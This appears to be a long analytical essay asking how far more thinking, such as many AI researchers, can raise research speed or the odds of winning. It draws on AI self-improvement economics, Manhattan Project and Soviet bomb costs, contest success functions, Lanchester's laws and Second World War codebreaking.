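Even AI research, which doesn't require growing cells or pouring concrete, depends on physical resources as well as thinking, because researchers test their ideas by training models on expensive chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that about 90 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work besides final training runs. If researchers and experiments are strong complements, a million AI researchers would spend most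 of their time waiting for chips. An attempt to measure how far research labor can replace experimental computing was inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers at AI companies how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers and the same chips, and how much more with twice the chips and the same researchers.

Cunningham and colleagues also calculate whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no increase in chips or human researchers. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score based on many tests. They estimate that raising a model's score by one point takes algorithms that are about 15 percent better, and that finding those algorithms takes about 15 percent more research effort. Each point therefore has to make research at least 15 percent more productive to make up for the extra effort the next one takes. Engineers at Anthropic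 reported that AI made them four times as productive after a rise of about 16 points since early 2025, which works out at 9 percent a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated the gain, but also that the effect of each point is growing. A shortage of chips could keep the effect from growing, but the gap between 9 and 15 percent doesn't show that chips are the cause.

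Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds a self-sustaining acceleration in 49 percent of simulations. In the model, this acceleration requires AI to take over more research tasks and also do them with less computing. If AI only takes over more tasks, the same chips are divided among more work, and if it only becomes more efficient, the tasks left to people limit progress. The simulations count the chips that run AI researchers but not those needed for experiments and for training new models, so a shortage of the latter could still stop an acceleration that occurs in the simulations.

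### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs, spent most of its money on factories, although it is a famous example of scientific genius winning a race. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* breaks down the project's spending to the end of 1945, using research for *Atomic Audit*, a 1998 book edited by Stephen Schwartz. In *The price of the Manhattan Project*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) converts the same figures into shares of total spending.

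| Site or purpose | Work | Millions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | Enriching uranium | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford | Making plutonium | 390 | 21% |
| Special materials | Uranium, graphite, fluorine | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos | Designing the bombs | 74 | 4% |
| Other research and development | | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy-water plants | Back-up for the reactors | 27 | 1% |

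A bomb needs either plutonium, which reactors make from uranium, or uranium with an unusually high proportion of the rare form uranium-235. Oak Ridge and Hanford were built to produce these materials. The project spent nearly three quarters of its money on building and equipping plants, and the rest on running them.

The project was little more than a theory in late 1942. Construction at Oak Ridge and Hanford took about a year to reach its full pace, and total employment peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, according to *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013). At most a couple of thousand of these people worked at Los Alamos. Turnover was high, with a fifth of Hanford's construction workers leaving in an average month, so Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on the project by August 1945. The United States tested the first bomb on 16 July 1945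 and bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki three weeks later.

Wellerstein argues that Germany came nowhere near a bomb because it never moved from laboratory work to industrial production, and that this mattered far more than whether Werner Heisenberg, its best-known nuclear physicist, fully understood chain reactions. The United States could afford the plants more easily, since the whole project cost less than 1 percent of its war spending. A smaller economy might not have been able to pay for turning the same idea into a weapon.

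### Why the Americans built several plants

The project built three plants at Oak Ridge to enrich uranium by different methods. K-25, which cost $512 million, forced uranium gas through fine barriers. Y-12, which cost $478 million, used magnets to separate the two forms of uranium. The much smaller S-50 relied on differences in temperature. Meanwhile, the reactors at Hanford made plutonium, which could be used in a bomb instead of enriched uranium.

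The project duplicated this work to avoid delays if one method failed. Wellerstein explains that the project built the heavy-water plants in case graphite failed to slow neutrons properly in the Hanford reactors. Graphite worked, so the project never used heavy water on a large scale during the war. The same reasoning would justify several enrichment plants. If the project had started each method only after the previous one failed, it could have lost a year or more each time.

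Better knowledge might therefore have saved a great deal of concrete and steel. If planners had known in 1942 which method of enriching uranium would work best, they might have built only one of the two big uranium plants. Each plant cost more than three times as much as Los Alamos and all other research and development combined. The saving would have been smaller if a single plant had needed to be larger to produce enough uranium in time.

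It is less clear that more thinking would have produced this knowledge. The planners were probably unsure how barriers, magnets and reactors would perform at full size, and building them was the surest way to find out. A hundred times as many physicists might have ruled out some designs on paper and caught some mistakes earlier, but they would still have had to build a plant to see how it ran.

### What a small cost share does not show

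Taken at face value, the table suggests that thinking contributed very little. Los Alamos and other research accounted for about 8 percent of the spending. In Jones's formula with θ = −1, making research infinitely good and free would have sped up the project by only about 17 percent.

Research was essential to the bomb despite its small share of the cost. Without the physics, nobody would have known what to build at Oak Ridge. In 1945 J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, told Congress that the bomb would not have been built without scientists, or by scientists alone. As with Hulten's rule, an input's cost share shows only the effect of small improvements in that input, and only if managers spend money where it does the most good. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, instead accepted a lot of waste to save time.

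The 8 percent also leaves out most of the engineering. Wellerstein says that physicists around the world already knew many of the basic ideas, and that the really difficult knowledge concerned chemistry, metallurgy and plant construction, which official accounts of the project kept secret. The project's patent officers recorded 5,600 inventions in 493 subject classes. Much of the thinking behind these inventions would be counted as part of the cost of a plant.

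A better design could also produce more bombs from the same material. The Hiroshima bomb fired one piece of uranium into another, which was simple but used a lot of uranium. The Nagasaki bomb squeezed its plutonium with explosives and needed much less material. After the July test showed that squeezing worked, Oppenheimer suggested using the uranium from the first type of bomb to make several of the second. Groves refused because the change would take time. Getting several bombs from the same uranium would have been worth as much as having several times the enrichment capacity, so design work could have replaced a large amount of plant. But the design became a reliable option only after a full-scale test, which needed plutonium from Hanford.

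### The Soviet bomb

The Soviet project comes close to an experiment in which a country receives the results of its rival's thinking but not the factories. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, passed information to Soviet intelligence. In October 1945 Lavrenti Beria, the head of the Soviet bomb project, received a detailed plan of the plutonium bomb, according to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*. The Soviet Union tested a bomb based on that design nearly four years later, on 29 August 1949, while the Americans had taken less than three years to go from paper to a working bomb.

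The Soviet Union first had to find uranium. It took some from East Germany and Czechoslovakia and searched for its own deposits, which prisoners then mined in Central Asia, according to a review of David Holloway's history of the project in The New York Review of Books. The first Soviet reactor for producing plutonium on an industrial scale started up only in June 1948, about 32 months after the plan arrived and 14 months before the test. Wellerstein has seen estimates that the project employed about 600,000 people in all, so the stolen plans do not seem to have made it much less laborious than the American project.

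Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017) recounts that Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist, told an interviewer that spies had saved the Soviet bomb project one or two years at most. The Soviet Union still had to make its own explosives, reactors and plutonium. If Flerov was right, the project would have taken five or six years after 1945 instead of four, so the stolen knowledge made it between 1.25 and 1.5 times as fast. He had some reason to play down the spies' help, and his interviewer thought he seemed reluctant to discuss it.

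The Soviet government also made poor use of what it knew. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, couldn't tell his colleagues where his information came from. He dropped hints at seminars, and Soviet physicists then did the research again (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 1995). Soviet leaders knew a great deal about the Manhattan Project during the war but felt no urgency to catch up, even as the Americans prepared their first test. A government that trusted the plans and shared them freely might have saved more time.

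The plans also didn't contain everything worth knowing. Holloway (2004), in *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, mentions start-up problems at both the plutonium reactor and the uranium enrichment plant. Skilled engineers can solve such problems faster than unskilled ones, so some of the four years went to thinking as well as to digging and building. Even knowing what had worked in America, Kurchatov pursued both plutonium and enriched uranium, as the Americans had, rather than relying on a single route. His scientists also worked on a heavy-water reactor.

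The American monopoly lasted four years, even though the design had leaked within months of the first test. In Jones's model, a country would gain a similar lead, 4.4 years, by doing research 1.44 times as fast for a decade. But the American lead lasted mainly because the Soviet Union lacked the necessary plants, mines and reactors, and still had to build them after its spies had delivered the plans.

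## How an edge in strength becomes a chance of winning

Better weapons, more output or faster research can make one side stronger than another, but the same edge can decide one contest and barely matter in another where luck plays a large part. Contest success functions quantify how much an edge changes each side's chance of winning.

### Ratios and differences

The most common of these functions is the ratio form,

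p = S₁^m / (S₁^m + S₂^m),

where p is the first side's chance of winning, S₁ and S₂ are the strengths of the two sides, and m is the decisiveness of the contest. The odds of winning are then (S₁/S₂)^m. A side with a 20 percent edge wins 54.5 percent of the time if m is 1, 63 percent if m is 3 and 86 percent if m is 10. If m is zero, strength makes no difference. As m grows without limit, even the slightest lead brings certain victory. Economists also read p as a share of the prize, such as territory or a market, rather than the chance of winning all of it.

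Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya explain in *Contest Functions* that the formula holds if each side's performance is its strength multiplied by luck, and luck follows a particular statistical distribution. The more luck varies, the lower m is. They also review work by Baye and Hoppe on research contests, where the formula has a simpler explanation. Suppose two firms compete to find the best design for a product, and one pays for ten independent attempts while the other pays for one. Each of the eleven attempts is equally likely to be the best, so a firm's chance of winning is its share of the attempts, as in the ratio form with m = 1. The first firm therefore wins 91 percent of the time.

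A side with a hundred times as many researchers would win 99 percent of such contests if each researcher made one independent attempt. It would win less often if its researchers were copies of one AI system with the same biases, or if they were short of laboratories.

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed an alternative that earlier work had ignored, in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two strengths:

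p = 1 / (1 + exp[k(S₂ − S₁)]).

Here k, like m, sets how much an edge in strength raises the chance of winning, but its value depends on the units in which we measure strength. With k = 0.04, a side with 120 units against 100 wins 69 percent of the time, and a side with 240 against 200 wins 83 percent. In the ratio form, the odds are the same in both cases because the stronger side is 20 percent ahead in each.

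Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, notes that the difference form gives two fighters against one the same chance of winning as 1,001 against 1,000, while the ratio form gives them the same chance as 2,000 against 1,000. But one extra fighter probably matters less in a large battle than in a small one, and a two-to-one advantage may matter more. Hwang therefore built a formula that has both forms as limiting cases.

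The choice of form matters a great deal in a long build-up. If two countries' industries both doubled every year while one stayed 20 percent ahead, the leader's chance of winning would stay the same under the ratio form but climb towards certainty under the difference form.

Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to apply under nearly ideal conditions, with a uniform battlefield, full information and weapons that never lose their effectiveness. He expected the difference form to apply when the weaker side has places to hide, information is poor, and the winner gets tired or distracted. Under those conditions, even a side that commits no forces keeps part of the prize. With k = 0.04, it would keep about 2 percent against 100 enemy units, compared with nothing in the ratio form.

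In the difference form, a side may therefore do best by giving in without a fight. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, one side values the prize four times as much as the other does. That side commits about 66 units and takes 93 percent of the prize, while the other commits nothing. Unequal effectiveness could lead to a similar result, so a lead in strength may win concessions that would not appear in any record of battles.

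The two forms also differ in how much an extra unit of strength adds to a side's chance of winning. In the ratio form with m at 1 or below, each extra unit adds less than the one before. With m = 3, each extra unit adds more than the one before until the side has 79 percent of its rival's strength, and less after that. In the difference form, this turning point comes when the sides are equal. Hirshleifer thought this fitted military experience better. He cited the military historian Trevor Dupuy, whose curves for Second World War battles have their turning point close to equality, with a slight shift that Dupuy attributed to German fighting skill. So unless m is low, a little extra strength helps a side most when it is nearly level with its rival.

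### Lanchester's laws

In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester modelled the fighting itself. Suppose two armies, with A and B soldiers, can shoot at each other freely. Each soldier in the first army puts a enemies out of action per day, and each soldier in the second puts b out of action. The armies then shrink at the rates

dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA.

If we multiply the first equation by aA and the second by bB, both right-hand sides become −abAB. The left-hand sides, aA·dA/dt and bB·dB/dt, are therefore equal, so aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the battle. If this difference is positive at the start, the second army runs out of soldiers first.

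Under Lanchester's square law, an army's strength is its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers, so an army with twice the numbers can match one whose soldiers are four times as good. If 1,000 soldiers fight 500 of the same quality to the end, the larger army wins with √(1,000² − 500²), or about 866, soldiers left.

Under the square law, better weapons are a weak substitute for numbers, since weapons a hundred times as good help only as much as having ten times as many soldiers. But good planning can also give a side an advantage, without extra soldiers or better weapons. Two equal armies of 1,000 would destroy each other if they met all at once. If one commander can catch the enemy in two separate groups of 500, his army beats the first group with 866 soldiers left and the second with 707 left.

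Hwang explains that the square law applies when soldiers can concentrate their fire. If they can't see their targets, as in guerrilla fighting, they hit more people when the enemy army is larger. Each army's losses then depend on the size of both armies, and aA − bB stays constant instead. Under this linear law, having twice as many soldiers offsets only a twofold enemy advantage in quality, so better weapons and training are worth more.

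Lanchester's equations don't include luck, so Hirshleifer treated them as the ratio form with an infinite m, where the stronger side always wins. Hwang thinks this can be misleading, because the equations approximate a process that is partly random. The approximation is good when the armies are large and unequal, but luck can decide a small or close battle.

Tests of Lanchester's equations on real battles have given mixed results. Hwang cites Engel and Samz, who each confirmed the theory with data from Iwo Jima, a small island where the Japanese garrison could neither retreat nor receive reinforcements. Analysts have also fitted the equations to daily records from two much larger battles, Kursk in 1943 and the Ardennes in 1944–45, and none of the basic laws matched the data well. The equations assume that every soldier fights all the time and equally well, but in these two battles units joined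 and left the fighting, and the advantage of defensive positions varied from day to day.

### Estimates from battles and wars

Economists usually assume a value for m, and few have tried to estimate it. Hwang tried to, using battles from seventeenth-century Europe and the Second World War, and measured strength by the number of soldiers where the records gave it. *Technologies of Conflict* (Jia and Skaperdas, 2011) reports that he found the ratio form fitted the seventeenth-century battles. The Second World War records give only the ratio of the two sides' combat power, so they cannot be used to test the difference form.

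Even if the ratio form fits well, m still has to be estimated. A study by Rotte and Schmidt, summarised by Jia and Skaperdas, allows a rough estimate. It used a database of battles since 1600 to examine what affected an attacker's chance of success. Attackers had, on average, just over twice as many soldiers as defenders. Around that average, raising the ratio by one, for example from two-to-one to three-to-one, added about 5 percentage points to the chance of success. If attackers won about half of their battles, this implies an m of only about 0.45 for troop numbers alone. The true value may well be higher, because commanders tend to send more troops against stronger positions, which makes numbers look less useful than they are.

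Other advantages had much larger effects. A one-step advantage in leadership added 45 percentage points, morale 27, intelligence 26, logistics 20 and surprise 14, while technology and training had no clear effect. Apart from morale, the factors with large effects depend heavily on thinking. Taken at face value, the results suggest that a side could gain more from better planning and information than from many extra soldiers. But Rotte and Schmidt emphasise that superior numbers remained crucial throughout the period, along with human factors such as leadership and morale.

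The ratings may also be biased, because the historians who scored each army's leadership knew who had won. Jia and Skaperdas cite work by Reiter and Stam, who think this bias is not severe, because a severe bias would have made the ratings more strongly related to the results. But leadership had the largest effect, and it is probably one of the easiest qualities to credit to an army because it won. It is unclear how much of any of these advantages a side could gain just by adding planners.

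Jia and colleagues describe further difficulties. Strength is hard to observe, and it can change in response to how the contest is going. Basketball coaches often rest their best players once a lead is safe, and a general who is winning may send troops elsewhere. Measured effort then depends on the result as well as affecting it. The usual formulas also give such similar predictions that researchers would need unrealistic amounts of data to tell them apart.

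For whole wars, the measured link between resources and victory is weak. *Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025) covers about 200 cases in which a country took part in a conflict with a clear winner. The country won in 61 percent of them. Spending 12 percent more on the military was associated with a chance of winning about 0.3 percentage points higher. At that rate, spending ten times as much would add only 6.5 points. (One passage of the paper links the gain to 1 percent more spending, but the regression results fit 12 percent.) Spending explained 3 percent of the variation in who won.

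We can't work out m from these figures, because m concerns relative strength and the calculation leaves out the rival's spending. Most of the conflicts in the wider data are between a state and rebels, who may have the kind of refuges that Hirshleifer had in mind. Benmelech and Monteiro also think the estimate is probably too low, because wars that military spending prevents never enter the data. Spending had a clearer effect on losses, as 12 percent more spending was associated with 3.4 percent fewer battle deaths for the country that spent it.

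Clear victories are also uncommon. The database that Benmelech and Monteiro used identifies a winner in only about 30 percent of conflicts. The basic forms of the contest success function assume that one side always wins, though some versions include the chance of a draw.

### From extra thought to the odds of victory

Jia and colleagues treat a side's strength as something it produces from many inputs, so we can combine a contest success function with the substitution formula used earlier for output. Suppose each side produces strength from thought, with a weight of 0.2, and material, with a weight of 0.8. Both sides start with one unit of each input, so both have a strength of 1, and the rival's strength stays at 1.

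If σ is 1, ten times as much thought multiplies the first side's strength by 10^0.2, or 1.58. If σ is 0.5, it multiplies strength by 1/(0.2/10 + 0.8), or 1.22, and even unlimited thought multiplies it by only 1.25. The table shows the resulting chances of winning.

| Thought | σ | Strength | m = 1 | m = 3 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.5 | 1.22 | 55% | 64% | 88% |
| Unlimited | 0.5 | 1.25 | 56% | 66% | 90% |
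| 10 times | 1 | 1.58 | 61% | 80% | 99% |
| 100 times | 1 | 2.51 | 72% | 94% | over 99.9% |

At m = 3, ten times as much thought gives an 80 percent chance of winning if σ is 1, but only 64 percent if σ is 0.5. With σ at 0.5, even unlimited thought gives only 66 percent. But a decisive contest can make up for a low σ. At m = 10, being 25 percent stronger is enough to win nine times in ten. Someone who expects material shortages to limit the gains from thinking could therefore still expect thinking to decide highly decisive contests, such as two similar firms bidding for one contract. In a war where luck plays a large part, the weaker side might have better than a one-in-four chance against an opponent with a hundred times as much thought, even if σ is 1.

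More material would often help more than extra thought. At m = 3 and σ = 0.5, doubling the first side's material gives it an 82 percent chance of winning, compared with 66 percent for unlimited thought. Destroying half of the rival's material gives the first side an 85 percent chance. This strengthens the earlier case for using extra planners to find weak links in the rival's economy.

A defender's advantage makes thought less valuable to an attacker. Jia and colleagues describe a version of the formula that gives the two sides different weights. If the defender's weight is three times the attacker's and m is 3, the attacker needs to be 44 percent stronger to have an even chance. Unlimited thought at σ = 0.5 makes the attacker only 25 percent stronger, so it would win 39 percent of the time.

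### Repeated contests

A small edge is worth more when two sides compete many times. A side with a 55 percent chance of winning each independent round has a 63 percent chance of winning most of 11 rounds, an 84 percent chance over 101 rounds and a 99.9 percent chance over 1,001. A trading firm or a team of hackers may play thousands of rounds in a year, but a country fights very few major wars.

A war is also made up of smaller contests, which can make it more decisive than any of its battles. Suppose m is 1 in each battle, so a side with a 20 percent edge wins 54.5 percent of them. Suppose also that the war ends when one side is ten victories ahead. By a standard result in probability theory, the odds of winning the war are the odds of winning one battle raised to the tenth power. The stronger side therefore wins the war 86 percent of the time, the same as in a single contest with m = 10.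 Because a long series of small engagements favors the stronger side, the weaker side should prefer to stake everything on one battle.

A long series of contests does not help a side that must win every one. A government with a 55 percent chance of surviving each of ten challenges has about one chance in 400 of surviving them all. Even at 90 percent each time, its chance of surviving all ten is only 35 percent.

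The rounds also have to be independent. If a hundred operations depend on the same faulty analysis, most of them may fail together. This risk is especially high for a side whose planners are all copies of one AI system.

An edge may not last, because rivals can copy it. Suppose a side has a 55 percent chance of winning each of the first ten rounds, but its rival then copies whatever gave it the edge, and the remaining 91 rounds are even. Its chance of winning most of the 101 rounds is then about 54 percent, compared with 84 percent if it had kept its edge throughout. A single clever idea would therefore bring only a brief advantage, and to stay ahead the side would have to find new methods as fast as its rival copied the old ones. More thinkers could help with that, and a side that gained resources from each win might pull further ahead.

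## Codebreaking in the Second World War

From the spring of 1941 the British read a large part of Germany's secret radio traffic, and they called the resulting intelligence Ultra. The Germans never found out, so they couldn't copy the advantage. Ultra is a good case for judging what thinking is worth in a war because it gave commanders only knowledge, and the records show what they learned and when.

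### Breaking Enigma

The German army, navy and air force enciphered much of their radio traffic on Enigma, a machine the size of a typewriter. When an operator pressed a key, current ran through a set of wired wheels and lit a lamp that showed a different letter. The wheels turned as he typed, so the same letter came out differently each time. A receiver needed the same settings to read the message, and these usually changed every day. Bletchley Park's *6 facts about the bombe* puts the number of possible settings at 159 quintillion.

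British codebreakers at Bletchley Park narrowed the search for Enigma settings by guessing words in the messages. Enigma never turned a letter into itself, and many German messages followed fixed patterns. Rohwer (1979), in *Der Einfluss der alliierten Funkaufklärung auf den Verlauf des Zweiten Weltkrieges*, explains that the codebreakers could often guess what a U-boat had reported from their own chart of ships' positions. The bombe, a machine designed by Alan Turing and his colleagues, then looked for settings that would turn the guessed words into the intercepted letters. Once the codebreakers had the settings, they could read everything else sent with them that day. But the Germans used up to about 50 sets of Enigma settings at once, and the codebreakers had to start searching for most of them again at midnight.

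*The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (Hinsley, 1992) is the fullest short account of what this work achieved. Hinsley worked at Bletchley and later became the official historian of British wartime intelligence. Bletchley's staff grew from about 120 in 1939 to nearly 7,000 by early 1944, according to History Today's *The Enigma of Ultra*. An exhibit on Google Arts & Culture gives a peak of around 10,000, including outstations. *Historical background*, an edited version of a secret report from the end of the war, lists 211 bombes and 1,939 people working on them, of whom 1,676 were women. Even 10,000 is less than a tenth of the Manhattan Project's peak staff.

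Bletchley could not have got the same results only by hiring more mathematicians. It had too few bombes to attack every cipher at once, so it attacked the most urgent ones first. In a talk called *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (1993), Hinsley said that even with the bombes, the codebreakers needed captured German material to break into any ciphers other than the air force's.

### Convoys and U-boats

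The Atlantic is the best place to look for Ultra's effect, because historians can count the ships. Britain's supplies came in convoys, groups of merchant ships that sailed together under escort. U-boats waited in a long line across the expected route, and the first to see a convoy called the others by radio. Their command also directed them by radio, so anyone who could read the messages knew where the line was.

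Bletchley broke the naval Enigma in June 1941 and read it with little delay until the end of January 1942. The Admiralty used the messages to steer convoys around the U-boats. Sinkings by U-boats fell from 282,000 tons a month in the four months ending in June to an average of 120,000 in the second half of the year, and to 62,000 in November. But Germany had also moved 21 U-boats, a third of its operational fleet, to the Mediterranean, and the US Navy began to escort convoys in September. Hinsley credits Ultra with the U-boats' move too, since Germany sent them after decrypts had helped the British sink Axis supply ships in the Mediterranean.

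Hinsley reports a saving of about 1.5 million tons of shipping, or 350 ships, after allowing for the growing number of U-boats at sea. Rohwer finds that the U-boat lines would have covered the convoys' original routes, and cautiously estimates that Ultra saved at least 1 million tons. That is about 230 ships of the same average size as Hinsley's.

Even 230 is a lot for six months. The historian Clay Blair, whom the Naval Historical Society of Australia cites, counted only 272 ships that U-boats sank from transatlantic convoys in the whole war, out of 43,526 that sailed. The figures are not fully comparable, because the monthly sinkings also include ships that sailed alone, and because the Allies had Ultra for much of the war. Still, Blair's count is a reason to prefer Rohwer's lower estimate.

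On 1 February 1942 the Atlantic U-boats began using an Enigma with a fourth wheel, and Bletchley could not read their messages for more than ten months. Sinkings rose sharply, mainly because the United States had entered the war and the U-boats had moved to its coast, where many ships sailed alone and unprotected. Of the 125 ships U-boats sank in May 1942, only about 10 percent were in convoy, according to Gannon's *Battle of Atlantic, Black May*. U-boats hunting alone sent few messages, so Ultra would have helped less than it had in 1941.

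The blackout did more damage after July, when the U-boats returned to the convoy routes. Bletchley broke the new cipher in December, probably with the help of documents captured from U-559, a U-boat sunk in the Mediterranean that autumn. Rohwer calculates that each U-boat on the North Atlantic routes sank an average of 250 tons of shipping a day from July to November, 221 in December and 51 in January. He estimates that rerouting convoys saved about 400,000 tons, or roughly 90 ships, between December and February.

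Some of January's fall had other causes. Behrens (1954), in *Effects on U-Boat Performance of Intelligence from Decryption of Allied Communication*, a study for the US Navy, mentions bad weather in early 1943. In January the U-boat command also complained in its diary that the Allies had left the routes they had used for six months. Convoys on a predictable route are easy to find, so changing routes could have helped the Allies even if they had read no German messages.

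Behrens also gives the losses in the North Atlantic for the months that followed.

| 1943 | Ships sunk by U-boats | U-boats sunk |
|---|---|---|
| February | 36 | 10 |
| March | 48 | 6 |
| April | 20 | 10 |
| May | 19 | 34 |

In the first 20 days of March, four successive convoys lost 41 of their 202 ships. Rohwer attributes the crisis mainly to a German security change that delayed decryption until 20 March. Hinsley emphasises that there were by then too many U-boats for convoys to avoid. The two explanations are compatible, since the average number of U-boats in the area rose from 35 in December to 70 in March.

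After that the Allies used Ultra more to fight U-boats than to avoid them. They sent their few spare escorts and long-range aircraft to the convoys that were about to run into a U-boat line. In the same months, aircraft began to cover the part of the mid-ocean that had been out of their range, the first escort carriers arrived, and warships received better radar and equipment for locating a U-boat by its radio signals. In late May Germany withdrew its U-boats from the North Atlantic convoy routes.

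Rohwer thinks that without Ultra this victory would have come at least three months later and the Allies would have lost another 500,000 tons of shipping. He ranks codebreaking and other radio intelligence first among the causes of the victory. Credit is hard to divide this way because the decrypts and the aircraft were complements. Aircraft were much more useful when commanders knew where to send them, but without aircraft and escorts, commanders could only have tracked the U-boats.

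### What the Germans could read

The German navy had codebreakers too, and they could read part of the cipher that the Allies used to direct convoys. Behrens examined 266 North Atlantic convoys between July 1942 and March 1944, leaving out the summer of 1943. The U-boat command had usable decrypts about 39 of them, and its U-boats were about twice as good at finding those convoys as at finding the others. Behrens estimates that the Allies lost more than 60 ships as a result.

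In early 1943, therefore, each side was using the other's messages to direct its vessels. Germany sometimes learned of a convoy's change of course and moved its U-boats to meet it. Britain had the advantage because it read more messages and read them sooner. According to Rohwer, only about 6 to 10 percent of Germany's decrypts arrived in time to direct an operation.

Both sides suspected a leak that spring. The German navy held an inquiry but missed its leak, concluding that radar, direction finding and sightings could explain everything the Allies knew. Rodger Winn, who tracked U-boats for the Admiralty, found better evidence in a decrypted German message that referred to the results of German codebreaking. The Allies' lead in codebreaking thus let them find their own leak. They changed their cipher in June, and the Germans lost their source.

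### Crete and Midway

In May 1941 Germany prepared to invade Crete by air and sea. Bletchley told General Bernard Freyberg, who commanded the island's defenders, the main targets, the postponements and finally the date of the attack. The defenders still lost. Rohwer attributes the defeat to German control of the air, which left the troops exposed and prevented the British fleet from staying nearby.

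The decrypts did increase German losses in taking the island, and Hinsley calls the German success a Pyrrhic victory. People at Bletchley felt at the time that commanders had wasted their work, but Hinsley later thought they had possibly been wrong. The military historian John Keegan, quoted in Carr's review of his work, thought "the almost mindless courage" of the German soldiers won the battle. If so, the defenders might have held on even without more aircraft.

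A year later Japan planned to attack Midway, an American island base in the Pacific. American codebreakers had broken into the main Japanese naval code but were unsure which place one of its labels stood for, so they tricked the Japanese into revealing it with a false radio message. Admiral Chester Nimitz had a weaker carrier force than Japan, but he was able to place it on the flank of the approaching fleet. In the battle of June 1942, American aircraft sank four Japanese carriers.

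Nimitz knew where the enemy was going and had ships he could send there in time. Freyberg's soldiers were already in place, but he lacked air cover, which decrypts could not provide. A force also gains more from surprise when the enemy's strength is concentrated in a few vulnerable ships, as at Midway, where the Americans destroyed three carriers in five minutes.

Luck could have changed the result at Midway. Rohwer says codebreaking made the battle possible, but its course depended on commanders' judgment, scouting aircraft, pilots' training and chance. In terms of a contest success function, codebreaking gave Nimitz's weaker fleet reasonable odds rather than certain victory.

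### Did Ultra shorten the war by years?

In his 1993 talk, Hinsley said that Ultra had shortened the war in Europe by at least two years and probably by four. The British Academy's *Extract relating to military intelligence work* records a more cautious estimate from him of certainly one year and perhaps two.

Hinsley thinks that without Ultra, General Erwin Rommel would have taken Egypt in the summer of 1942, after beating the British at Gazala. The Allies would then have needed at least another year to clear North Africa, which would have ruled out landing in France in 1944. If they had given up on the Mediterranean and headed straight for France, they would first have had to defeat U-boats that Ultra had not weakened. By 1945 Germany would have finished its coastal defenses and brought new U-boats, jet aircraft and V-weapons (flying bombs and rockets) into full use. He therefore puts the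 landing in 1946 at the earliest, followed by a longer fight across France and Germany.

The first step has good support. Claude Auchinleck, the British commander, said at the time that Rommel would certainly have reached Cairo but for Ultra, and the decrypts show that Rommel's army was asking for maps of Egyptian cities. Ultra also helped the Allies in the Atlantic, but the size of its effect there is much less certain. Rohwer estimated that losing Ultra would have caused a delay of three months or more, but he assumed that the Allies lost it only in the spring of 1943, when American shipyards and aircraft factories were about to supply the missing forces anyway. Losing it from 1941 would have done more harm, though nobody can say how much.

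There is also strong evidence that Ultra made the 1944 landing safer. The Allies identified and located 58 German divisions in the west with only two errors that mattered in the fighting. When decrypts showed reinforcements moving into Normandy, planners changed the landings at Utah beach. They could also check whether German commanders believed in the fictional Allied army in south-east England.

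The last step, from a missed invasion in 1944 to a war that lasted until 1947 or later, is mostly guesswork. Hinsley leaves open whether the Soviet Union would have defeated Germany in the meantime. The atomic bomb is a bigger problem for his estimate, because the United States had one by July 1945 and its uranium and plutonium plants did not depend on Ultra. When someone raised this after the 1993 talk, Hinsley replied that careful counterfactual history could not really take the bomb into account, but he thought there was a good chance that the Allies would have used it on Germany. The war in Europe ended in May 1945, so the bomb might have limited the delay to months. The claim that Ultra shortened the war by about a year is therefore much easier to defend than the claim that it did so by four.

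Hinsley and Rohwer both think the Allies would have won without Ultra, because their combined resources were so much larger than the Axis's. Keegan goes further in *Intelligence in War* (2003), arguing that "it is force, not fraud or forethought, that counts". He accepts that the better-informed side usually fights on better terms, but thinks information rarely decides the outcome once two armies meet.

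In his review *Intelligence in War*, Warner objects that hardly any historian claims otherwise. Another review, published by the Hoover Institution, finds that Keegan's own examples support the opposite conclusion. The Confederate general Stonewall Jackson held off much stronger forces in the Shenandoah Valley for as long as he knew more than they did. The reviewer also objects that if a historian breaks every battle down into many causes, as Keegan does, no single cause will ever look decisive.

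The Los Angeles Times review *A fight between spies and might* (2004) points out that Keegan's case is weakest in the Atlantic, where the main problem was to find or avoid the enemy. The reviewer thinks one destroyer with good intelligence could achieve more than a hundred without it. That is probably a large exaggeration, because Behrens measured a similar advantage for the U-boats, and it only doubled the rate at which they found convoys.

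### Forces to use the knowledge

In the Mediterranean, the value of the same intelligence changed quickly as the British lost and regained the means to act on it. In late 1941 they knew from decrypts when Rommel's supply ships would sail, and the share they sank rose from 20 to 50 percent. Germany responded by sending more aircraft and U-boats, which put the British base at Malta out of action. The codebreakers could still read the shipping messages, but the British had little left to attack with. After resupplying Malta in the summer of 1942, the British destroyed 41 percent of the fuel shipped to Rommel in the second half of August.

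Germany made that response without knowing about Ultra. If it had known, it could have changed its ciphers, so to protect the secret the British gave up some opportunities to use Ultra. Before attacking a supply ship, they sent an aircraft or submarine to "find" it and report the sighting by radio. Hinsley says the Axis came to believe that Britain had 400 submarines in the Mediterranean, when it had 25. In the Atlantic, the British spread stories about miraculous radar. The Germans then spent their effort on countering submarines and radar that didn't exist.

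The British could also draw the wrong conclusions from messages they had decrypted. In early 1941 they knew that Rommel had orders to stay on the defensive, so his attack surprised them, and he recaptured almost all of eastern Libya in 11 days. Rohwer adds that Rommel later exaggerated his shortages in his reports to get more supplies. Winston Churchill read the decrypted reports and pressed his generals into offensives that failed.

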